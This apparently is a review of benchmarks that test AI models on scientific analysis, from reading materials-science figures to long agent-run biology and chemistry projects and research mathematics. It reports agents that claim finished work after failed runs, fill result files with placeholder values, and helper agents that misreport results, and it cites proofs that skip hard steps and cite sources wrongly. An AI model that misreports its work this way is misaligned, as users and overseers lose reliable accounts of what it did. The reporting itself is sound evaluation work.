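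Tools helped very little. Eleven models could search the web, and ten of those could also run code, but the best score rose only to 56.1%, a gain smaller than the margin of error. This is a little surprising, because many of the questions come from published papers that a search might find. Han and colleagues attribute the small gain to how models use search results, which can add general knowledge that goes beyond what the experiment in the question supports.

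SEE is meant to reward conclusions that stay within the evidence, and the SEE paper criticises other benchmarks for accepting right answers reached by going beyond it. But SEE is also scored by comparing the final answer with a key. Careful question-writing can make answers that go beyond the evidence less likely to match the key, but those that match by luck still earn the point.

The four science-trained models, all from the Intern family, averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for the 24 general-purpose models. As with HoneyBee on MSQA, this gap doesn't show the effect of the science training, because it isn't a comparison with the models that the four were trained from.

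*Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* reports a similar result. On its 1,500 questions across 21 tasks, models did worse as the questions required more expertise and finer perception.

### What happens when the training images are wrong

If models rely on memory, one remedy is to train them on real experimental images paired with correct explanations. *MATRIX* did this, then deliberately corrupted the pairs to test what the images had contributed.

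The benchmark has four kinds of question. Theory and research-reasoning questions come from postgraduate courses and graduate exams. For hypothesis questions, the model reads the opening of a paper and proposes what to investigate next. For interpretation questions, the model sees a figure from a paper, such as an SEM micrograph, an XRD pattern, an EDS spectrum or a TGA curve, with a little of the surrounding text. All answers are written explanations, and GPT-5.1 marks them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

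The researchers started from Qwen2-VL-7B-Base, which accepts images and has about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on text questions alone, one on figures with explanations, and one on both. The training data came from different papers and course material than the test. They then repeated the combined training three times, once with the answers shuffled among the figures, once with the figures shuffled, and once with the figures removed.

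| Training | Image tasks | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Text only | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Figures only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Both, answers shuffled | under 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Both, figures shuffled | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Both, figures removed | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The scores are averages over the five image tasks and the three text tasks. Correct pairs raised the image score by 0.14, while text training alone raised it by only 0.03, so the model probably had not just learned to write the sort of answer the judge scored highly.

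All three faulty versions did worse on images than the model with no extra training. A model trained to describe figures it isn't given learns to invent descriptions, and it apparently keeps inventing them when it does get a figure. The version trained on shuffled answers learned to describe some other figure, which explains its score near zero. So the drop in scores shows how badly wrong pairs can mislead a model, and it exaggerates how much the properly trained model relies on the images. A more direct test would remove or swap the images when testing the properly trained model.

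The text scores were much steadier. *MATRIX* argues that training on figures also improves reasoning about text, because the model learns better concepts of things like peak broadening. There is some support for this, since training on figures alone improved the text score even though the test questions had no images. But the explanations that accompany the figures are text about materials, and the model learns from them too. With the figures removed, the model kept about 0.07 of its 0.12 gain on text tasks, so the pictures themselves account for at most 0.05. The image scores move in steps of 0.005, which is what 50 questions per task would produce, and with so few questions a difference of 0.05 on one task could be chance.

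The model also improved outside materials science. Its score rose from 71% to 79% on ScienceQA, a general science test, and from 43.5% to 71.8% on the text questions of PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The training included no biology. But the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from simply learning to answer questions. The score on SciBench, which requires calculation, barely changed from 10%.

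All the models compared were small, with around seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models without special training, averaged 0.69 on the text tasks and 0.39 on the image tasks, so a small model can write well about materials but interpret their data poorly. The gap may be narrower in the much larger models that lead SEE. TGA curves, which are single lines on a graph, were generally easier for the small models than micrographs and diffraction patterns.

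### Raw results from the laboratory

Nearly all of these tests either take most of their images from textbooks and published papers or plot clean data. Researchers choose figures for publication that show their results clearly. Most of the images and data they work with are messier, and some come from failed experiments.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks on raw data from biology laboratories. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report, OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, drew the tasks from real experiments. The tasks include images of gels, plates of bacterial colonies, micrographs and instrument readings.

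OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on published figures may miss the ambiguity of real laboratory results. Gels are one example. A gel separates DNA or protein by size into bands, and a researcher checks for a band in the expected place. The band is usually sharp in a paper, but in the laboratory it may be faint, smeared or slightly too high. The researcher then has to decide whether the experiment worked, whether to repeat it, or whether the gel itself went wrong.

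Ambiguous images make an answer key harder to write. If specialists disagree about a smeared band, the key is only one person's opinion, unless someone repeated the experiment or confirmed the result by another method. This is less of a problem for tasks from real projects, because the laboratory often found out later what had happened. BioBasicsBench has 100 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of five points. It can detect a large improvement between generations of models but can't rank close competitors.

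## Can models carry an analysis through many dependent steps?

Models can now carry out analyses that last for hours, but they often get some part wrong. In the main tests of whole analyses, which largely prescribe the method, the best models fully meet the requirements between a fifth and a half of the time. In a study that let models choose the method, they did all the engineering but produced poor research.

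### How errors accumulate

Reading a gel or a diffraction pattern is usually one step in a longer analysis, and later steps depend on the result. Suppose an analysis has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole analysis succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A model that scores 99% on a nearly saturated exam might therefore complete long analyses more than twice as often as one that scores 95%, even though their exam scores look similar.

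This is only a rough guide, partly because errors cluster. Suppose the model gets 99.9% of steps right in the half of the analyses that cover familiar material, and 90.1% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model now completes 98% of the familiar analyses and 12% of the unfamiliar ones, or 55% overall.

A model can also check and repair its work. If it catches and fixes four out of five errors, its accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. But if checking also introduces an error into one in a hundred correct steps, the success rate rises only to 67%.

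### Where textbook solutions go wrong

A benchmark can score the final answer or the steps that lead to it. Scoring the final answer is easier, but a solution with one slip in the last line gets the same zero as one that is wrong throughout. Scoring the steps shows where a solution failed, but it needs a reference solution, which a valid alternative route may not match. The scorer also has to decide how to treat errors that carry forward. If a model misreads a composition on a phase diagram, every number calculated from it will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

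Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort wrong answers on MatSciBench, their set of textbook problems, into five categories, counting only the first error in each solution. The answers came from five older models that don't reason at length before answering. These models most often lacked some piece of materials knowledge, miscalculated or misunderstood the problem. They invented content less often.

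The pattern was different for problems with images. Of 781 errors, 69% came from misreading the figure and only 7% from calculation, so these solutions mostly failed at the start. Accuracy was 67% when the image was a data table, but 27% when it was a plot of mechanical behaviour, where the model has to estimate values between the axis marks.

The reasoning models had their largest lead on the questions labelled hard, which drew the longest answers. We would expect the lead to grow this way if errors accumulate with each step. But in an earlier version of the paper, which based the labels on one model's answers instead of six, difficulty hardly affected the reasoning models. The result may therefore depend on how the questions are labelled.

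Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing errors in the five older models. In one, the model could write Python code and see the output. In the other, called self-correction, the model answered, looked for problems in its answer and revised it. The table gives the accuracy on the 1,025 questions without images.

| Model | Reasoning only (%) | With Python (%) | With self-correction (%) |
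|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4 | 70.2 | 67.7 |

Using Python helped four of the five models slightly, while self-correction hurt four. Across all five, self-correction turned 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right. Judging from the published scores, the models changed about one in ten of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected about one in seven of their wrong ones. At those rates, self-correction helps only a model that is right less than about 58% of the time, and all five were better than that.

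In 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a solution takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem, so a model that lacks the knowledge can't check its work reliably. Python's output, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own work. The newer reasoning models check themselves as they go, and most of them scored higher on the same questions, so self-checking can probably be learned to some extent.

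### Twenty biology papers redone from raw data

Textbook problems are short, so to test something closer to a whole study, researchers use agents, which are models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) at Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI systems for research, built the 20 tasks in *BixBench3* from published papers in computational biology.

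The agent receives the paper's raw data (67 gigabytes on average), a research objective, instructions on which methods to use and a list of the result files to produce. It has up to 24 hours and can download software, but another language model screens its requests for web pages and refuses any that could reveal the answer, such as the original paper. In one task, about a roundworm gene called TCER-1, the agent gets raw sequencing data from normal worms and two mutant strains. It measures the activity of genes and of small regulatory RNAs separately, then combines the results to find which changes go together.

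A program grades each of the 138 result files by comparing it with the published version. For a table of gene activity, the score might be the product of separate scores for how well the rows, columns and numbers match. A file needs 0.80 to pass, so 0.93 on all three is just enough, while 0.90 on all three gives 0.73 and fails.

Koch and colleagues set the pass mark by having specialists rate 25 files from one model, GLM 5.2. A rating of at least 4 out of 5 meant that any differences from the published file didn't change its main interpretation. Files rated 4 or higher scored 0.80 on average, which became the pass mark. Some acceptable files must therefore score below 0.80 and fail, so the pass rates probably understate how many files a specialist would accept.

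When Edison Scientific launched *BixBench3* (2026) in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, with 48%. Gemini 4 Argon (52.3%), Claude Fable 5.1 (51.5%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (50.2%) have since passed 50% on its leaderboard. The top score has risen by about six of the 138 files, so either progress on this test has been slow or the highest achievable score is well below 100%. A perfect score could be out of reach because some of the published files may contain mistakes and some methods may not be described well enough to repeat exactly.

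Pass rates did not fall consistently with distance from the raw data, as they would if errors simply accumulated. Averaged over the 13 models, 30% of the files one step from the raw data passed, 44% of those two steps away, and 24% of those three or more steps away. The paper's abstract pools the one-step and two-step files, which gives 36% against 24% and hides the rise from one step to two. A later file can pass when an earlier one fails because some later results are less sensitive to small errors. For example, a list of the genes that changed most may be right even if the counts behind it are slightly off.

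Data size mattered more. Models averaged 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes and 10% on tasks with more than 100. Large files take longer to process and leave less time to recover from a mistake.

To find out why runs failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read a record of each one and tag it with up to ten kinds of failure. Stopping early and repeating the same failing command were each about twice as common in the worst quarter of runs as in runs overall. Among the best 65 runs, only one stopped early and none got stuck repeating a command. Low-scoring runs were also more likely to have missing samples, made-up or placeholder values in the result files, or software that the agent never got working. The worst runs less often used the right method with the wrong settings, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake.

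Models with more tags tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.92). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 was given each run's grades when it tagged the run, and poor grades may have led it to tag more faults.

Some failures were formatting errors rather than mistakes in biology. Claude Opus 5 came seventh at launch with 41%, largely because it didn't follow the required file format on three tasks. On one of them, it replaced the required column names with its own, so the grading program treated the columns as missing. Excluding those three tasks, it would have come second, 0.3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

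### Mostly complete work

BixBench3 gives a model credit for each file that passes, but *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed only if the submission meets every requirement. Its 97 tasks cover quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move), materials characterisation and three other areas. The developer of Apodex 1.1, one of the tested models, ran the study.

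In one task, the agent receives a photograph of a chromatography plate, on which the compounds in a mixture travel different distances and show up as spots. The plate shows samples taken at five times during a reaction, side by side. The agent has to identify and measure the spots, work out how far the reaction had gone at each time and recommend when to stop it. It must submit working code, several tables, an annotated image and a report that agree with one another. Each task has its own program to grade the files, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the parts that a program can't.

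Su and colleagues tested twelve models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, each passing 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), yet GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 points out of 100. Errors across many dependent steps can explain this gap. If each task had 12 equally weighted requirements and a model met each one 88% of the time, it would average 88 points but meet every requirement on only about 22% of the tasks.

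The gap between average score and pass rate varied greatly by field. The two figures in each row of the table may come from different models.

| Field | Tasks | Best average score | Best pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60 |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38 |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20 |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9 |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4 |
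| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0 |

Oddly, electrochemistry has the highest average score but no passes. The model judge may be part of the reason. It assesses each criterion three times, and a submission needs an average of at least 99.9 to pass. If the judge rejects a three-point criterion in one of the three rounds, an otherwise perfect submission drops to 99 and fails. Among failed submissions, the judge found something lacking in 97% in materials characterisation and 95% in analytical chemistry, but only 43% in quantum chemistry, where pass rates were highest. Having specialists do some of the tasks and grading their work in the same way would show whether full marks are realistic.

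Su and colleagues also examined how agents reported their own work across 970 runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running a model as an agent. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message saying in some form that the work was complete, as did 90% of the runs that passed. About 15% of the roughly 750 runs that ended this way had passed, compared with 12% of all runs, so the message was almost no help in judging whether a run had succeeded.

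Many of these messages were closer to overconfidence than deception, because a submission that scores 95 is nearly complete. But 61% of the failed runs that scored below 50 also ended with such a message, and a user who relied on it would have been badly misled.

Errors were also a poor guide to whether a run passed. At least one command or tool failed in 94% of the runs that passed and 81% of those that didn't, so successful agents evidently hit errors and recover from them.

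### Using the software of a materials laboratory

Many materials scientists do their analysis in specialised desktop programs, which an agent has to operate with a mouse and keyboard. In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 204 tasks in ten tools. These include JADE for diffraction patterns, Avantage for XPS spectra, DigitalMicrograph for electron microscopy, the plotting program OriginPro and several databases that the agent queries with code. In the desktop programs, the agent sees the screen and can take up to 50 actions. A program then checks the final state, which must meet every criterion for the task to count as a success.

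Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the desktop programs, meeting about half of the criteria and fully completing 25% of the tasks. Tasks had 3.4 criteria on average, so it would have completed only 10 to 15% of them if its errors were independent. Errors instead clustered by task, as in the example of familiar and unfamiliar analyses, so models tended to get a task either mostly right or mostly wrong.

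Models succeeded most often on the tasks with the loosest checks. GPT-5.4 completed 85% of the tasks on OPTIMADE, a system for searching many materials databases at once, but the check required only a valid query and valid output, because different databases can give different answers. It also completed 69% of the OriginPro tasks, where the check required only that the agent had saved an image file in the right place. A model judge scored the quality of the plot separately. On the Materials Project database, where answers had to match a reference value within 0.1%, no model got more than 25%.

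Models often stopped too soon. On the desktop programs, 40 to 70% of the runs that agents chose to end had not met all the criteria. Agents also clicked in the wrong place, got stuck repeating actions or didn't know the program's quirks. JADE, for example, opens with a window that blocks data files from loading, and an agent has to know to close it.

Wu and colleagues checked for that last kind of failure by running some of the tests without the written instructions that agents normally get for each program. Success by ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 fell from 25% to 5% on JADE and from 20% to zero on DigitalMicrograph. Each drop is only four tasks out of 20, but success fell on both programs. The models tested are also older than those in the other two benchmarks, and newer ones may know the programs better.

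### Open-ended research

The tests described so far give the agent a defined task and a list of outputs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent only a research question. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

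Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with a budget of $3,000 for its own use, plus credits for running experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave Claude's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

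The agents then gave up on those ideas too quickly. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the detection question, the agent tried six ways of spotting unusual data, dropped all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a huge leap". Six failed attempts on small or artificial datasets are weak evidence about methods the agent never tried.

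The agents also received regular reviews from other AI models, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The criticism was largely sound, but the agents didn't act on the main points. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. In MatSciBench, by contrast, models had changed correct answers because of faults they imagined.

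Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error.

The study is small, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the AI reviewers, which had no such stake, rejected the papers too. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

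The result may already be out of date, because stronger models have since come out. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research.

### Separating judgement from tools and persistence

A wrong column name and a wrong conclusion both make an analysis fail, but they need different remedies. Failures with tools and persistence often have fairly mechanical remedies. Written instructions raised success on JADE from one task in 20 to five in 20. A program that checked file formats before submission would have moved Claude Opus 5 from seventh to second place on BixBench3. Rerunning the agent's code on the raw data and comparing the output files can catch placeholder data. Agents' claims of completion are unreliable, so something other than the agent should check whether the work is finished.

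Keeping a model working for longer doesn't by itself fix poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about unusual data with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the model whenever it stopped with time and money left and gave it a fresh review each time. The agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent most of its $3,000 budget switching between ideas, which left little to test its best one properly. The money ran out in just over two days, and the agent's paper had many of the same weaknesses as the earlier ones.

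BixBench3 and the study by Kirgis and colleagues therefore test nearly opposite abilities. In BixBench3, the scientist has already chosen the question and the methods, and agents still fail to reproduce about half of the results. In the Kirgis study, the agents did the technical work well but made poor research decisions. One practical response is to have a scientist make the main decisions and an agent carry them out, which is the arrangement simulated in BixBench3. A scientist who looked at the detection project on the first day could have told the agent to try its ideas on larger, more realistic datasets before dropping them.

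Judgement is harder to grade because there is rarely a single correct choice to compare with. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of complete physics projects, uses two sets of rubrics. One applies to every task and covers general conduct, such as whether the agent invented results, validated its findings and supported its claims with evidence. Specialists write the other for each task, to assess the physics and how well the agent carried out the project. Scoring the two separately would show whether an agent that understands the physics is also careful with evidence.

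Benchmarks can use simulated data to grade judgement without relying on experts' opinions. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of 129 problems in genetics and medicine, gives the agent little guidance and requires it to make between 3 and 13 statistical decisions, each depending on earlier ones. The agent might have to decide whether to exclude a suspicious batch of samples before estimating a drug's effect. Because the data are simulated, the correct estimate is known, and an agent can reach it by any sound method. However, simulated data contain only the complications their designers thought to include.

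## What evidence would show that a model can do research-grade analysis?

A single high score can't show that a model does research-grade analysis, because leaked answers, a faulty answer key or lucky guesses can all produce one. In mathematics, AI systems have shown they can do one kind of research by proving new results, which other people or a computer can check. Research-grade analysis is harder to demonstrate in materials science, where a prediction has to be compared with a measurement and one correct prediction is weak evidence.

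### A claim narrow enough to test

Bean and colleagues break construct validity into several parts. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the ability, and predictive validity if its scores predict how well a model later does in real use. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they do not agree with those from tests of other abilities. Only 53.4% of the 445 papers in their review offered any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

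The claim also has to be narrow. Research includes choosing a question, designing experiments, analysing the results and deciding what to do next, and no benchmark covers all of that. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked only for proofs in *First Proof Second Batch*, a test of research mathematics, because they had no concrete way to measure whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or definitions. In materials science, a testable claim might be that a model can predict the strength of a new alloy from its processing and characterisation data as accurately as a specialist in such alloys.

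A benchmark would have to meet seven requirements to support a claim like that:

| Requirement | How to check it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Answers not yet public | Use unpublished results and keep a record of web searches | Scores are much lower on unpublished results than on published ones |
| A correct key | Specialists redo the items without seeing the key; laboratories repeat measurements | Scores jump when someone corrects the key |
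| Graders that agree with experts | Experts mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them | The grader passes answers that experts reject |
| A human baseline with stated conditions | Specialists answer the same items with known time and tools | People do badly because they are outside their field |
| Scores that depend on the evidence | Remove or change the data in the question | The score hardly moves |
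| Repeated runs | Run every item several times and report the average | The published score is the best of several attempts |
| Success outside the test-makers' field | Use items from another group and another subfield | The model's lead shrinks or disappears |

### Results that nobody could look up

Access to published answers can raise a model's score a great deal. Wu and colleagues varied models' web access on 500 of the advances in CUSP, their forecasting benchmark. On questions about when an advance would appear, GPT-5.4's score (out of 1) rose by 0.07 when the model could search material from before the end of its training data, and by a further 0.44 when it could search everything, including reports of the advance itself.

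*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep AI agents from getting their answers from published results. Each of its 116 tasks, 31 of them in materials science, describes a set of real laboratory experiments. An agent has eight hours to rank the experiments by a measured result, such as the conductivity of a battery electrolyte made with different solvents. It can search the web, but it isn't told which study the task comes from and isn't allowed to look for that study's results. Of the tasks, 100 come from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments.

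The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. If there are no ties,

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank errors)/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of experiments. With four experiments, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. That sounds good, but one random ranking in six does at least as well, so only a perfect ranking of four would be hard to put down to luck.

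GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 on the published tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher, but a safety filter stopped it on 56 of the 100 tasks, and its score of 0.478 is adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks it completed. In the median run, the agent ordered 64% of the pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Leaks don't seem to explain these results. Eleven of the thirteen agents completed at least nine of the unpublished tasks, and all eleven beat random ranking. Six scored lower than their averages on the published tasks, and five scored higher. The two sets differ in subject and difficulty, and 16 tasks are too few to detect a small effect, but if leaks had helped a lot, all eleven would probably have scored lower on the unpublished tasks.

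### A correct key and competent graders

Expert review can miss many errors in a benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and found errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, and models' scores rose.

When the answer key is a measurement, specialists can't find an error by reworking the problem, so someone has to repeat the experiment. Tu and colleagues' unpublished experiments included repeat measurements. For the published tasks, they avoided comparing values so close that their order might be due to experimental noise.

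Long answers to open questions need graders who know the field. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work this takes. It covers the cuprates, copper-oxide ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, for reasons physicists still dispute. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions. The researchers collected papers from the reference lists of 15 review articles, added some recent ones and kept the 1,726 that reported experiments.

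They then put the questions to six systems from late 2024. Four searched the web, and the other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system built for the study, answered from the collected papers. Nine specialists rated the text of the answers good, acceptable or bad on balance, completeness, brevity and use of evidence, without knowing which system had written them. The comparison used a grade only if the same specialist had graded all six systems on that question, so a strict grader could not lower the score of just one system.

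NotebookLM did best on balance, completeness and evidence. The better sources probably helped, but it was also instructed to summarize the major points of view, which is close to what the specialists graded as "balance". Several of the researchers work at Google, though the blind grading limits how much that could have affected the results.

The specialists also found faults that matching answers against a key would miss. One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of state at absolute zero that some theories use to explain the materials' behaviour. The specialists expected ten lines of evidence, but the best answers gave only a few. Some of the missing evidence was in papers the system had been given, but those papers didn't use the phrase "quantum critical point". In another case, a system cited early results on how electrons pair up in some cuprates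 but not the later papers in the collection that revised them.

Few people can grade such answers, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their results were out of date by the time they wrote them up. Newer models may not make the same mistakes. Experts can save time by grading one set of answers, which can then be used to check automatic graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this for mathematics, with a benchmark made from the referees' reports on First Proof's AI-written proofs.

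### People, controls and repeated runs

A human baseline is more informative the better the participants' expertise matches the questions. Two doctoral students answering questions from OmniMatBench's 19 subfields can't show what specialists would score. For SciPredict, the benchmark of experimental outcomes, Sehwag and colleagues recruited participants who had not helped write the questions and matched them to questions by expertise. The participants also answered a second time after reading the background notes, as the models did. Tu and colleagues mainly compare agents with random rankings, so their results don't show whether a chemist would have done better than the agents.

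Removing the evidence is a familiar check for questions with images, and it works for text too. In the copper alloy problem from FrontierMat, a tester could delete the grain sizes or swap them for those of a different alloy. A model that was using the original sizes should change its answer or say that it can no longer calculate the effect.

Agents may also rely on a rule of thumb and ignore the details. In one of Tu and colleagues' tasks, agents had to rank four temperatures by a strain sensor's electrical response. Ten of the thirteen agents put the temperatures in simple rising or falling order and scored either 0.222 or −0.222, because the real response followed no such trend. Claude Opus 5.5 modelled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978, although it reported low confidence. Across the benchmark, the agents' rankings agreed with one another (0.52) more than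 with the measurements (0.33), so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

Results also vary between runs. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five more times on each of 29 tasks. Scores on the same task were usually close, but on one about underwater adhesives they ranged from 0.238 to 0.975. Most of the difference came from three designs that the model ranked correctly in two runs and in reverse order in two others.

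A model's best-of-many score can be much higher than its average. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. The second figure is useful if users can easily tell which of the 32 answers is right. A materials laboratory usually can't, since it may have to run an experiment to check each one.

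### How many items a test needs

Suppose a model scores about 55% and we want to know its accuracy to within 3 points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of items needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45/0.03² = 1,056

or about 1,060. FrontierMat's 330 problems would give a margin of about 5 points, and 100 problems would give nearly 10. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Comparing two models takes more. Suppose one would get 55% of all such questions right and the other 50%, and we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each model answers its own separate set of items, each set needs

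n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50)/0.05² = 1,560

If both models answer the same items, what matters is the share d on which exactly one of them is right:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.05²)/0.05²

When d is 20%, about 620 items are enough. If the models' successes were unrelated, d would be 50% and the comparison would again need 1,560 items. Testing the models on the same items helps because good models tend to find the same questions hard.

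These figures assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about one paper aren't, because a model that misunderstands the paper may miss all ten. Repeated runs don't replace extra items, because they reduce the randomness in a model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

Good questions are expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on SciPredict's 405 questions, or about $830 and 18 hours each. At that rate, 1,060 questions would cost about $880,000. The expense may be one reason so few benchmarks are large enough, but it doesn't excuse omitting the margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

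### Learning more from each solution

A cheaper option is to get more information from existing items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, described earlier, tested this on past model releases. For each half-year, it took the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and treated them as a saturated benchmark. A language model judge compared pairs of correct solutions to those questions, and the study used the judge's verdicts to predict how well each new model would do on the harder questions.

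For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model matched the average earlier one. The typical miss fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 on the study's ability scale. The improvement was clearest in programming and cybersecurity. In science the error fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but that could have been due to chance.

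The method failed badly in mathematics on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Its error was 0.24 for ordinary models and 6.20 for the reasoning models, and hiding the reasoning models' long reasoning from the judge only halved their error. A laboratory could use this method to compare similar models on a saturated exam, but the method might miss a sudden jump in ability, which is when an accurate test matters most.

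### Why mathematics is easier to settle

The First Proof project is an example of a careful test of research ability, and it was hard to design. In February 2026, *First Proof* set ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research. The organisers encrypted the answers and let anyone attempt the questions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped the AI. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

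For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues collected ten new problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors described each proof's strategy and difficulty in advance. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt. About 30 specialists then refereed the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

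Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports four or five passes for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and six or seven for a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which lets the same ChatGPT model consult other models when it gets stuck. The totals are ranges because some solutions were borderline between minor and major revisions.

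The referees noted strengths and flaws that a pass rate doesn't measure. One proof used a new approach that impressed them. But many solutions covered the routine steps in detail and skipped the hardest one, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. On another problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof the contributor had already published, and several solutions borrowed its wording without citing it.

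The third batch, in October 2026, had ten new problems and penalised wrong proofs, while a blank answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, the newer version of the Zurich and Aarhus system, got nine correct and GPT-6 Astra got seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems are also too few to rank systems precisely. A system that could solve half of all such problems would still get at least seven correct about 17% of the time.

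FrontierMath has more problems and shows the same trend. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94%, compared with GPT-5's 29% the year before. Corrections to the answer key explain some of the increase, but GPT-5 would have scored only about 70% even with every faulty problem counted as correct. The benchmark falls short on one requirement. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

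New proofs are stronger evidence than either benchmark, because nobody had a solution that could have leaked. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Astra had proved ten open problems. The proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

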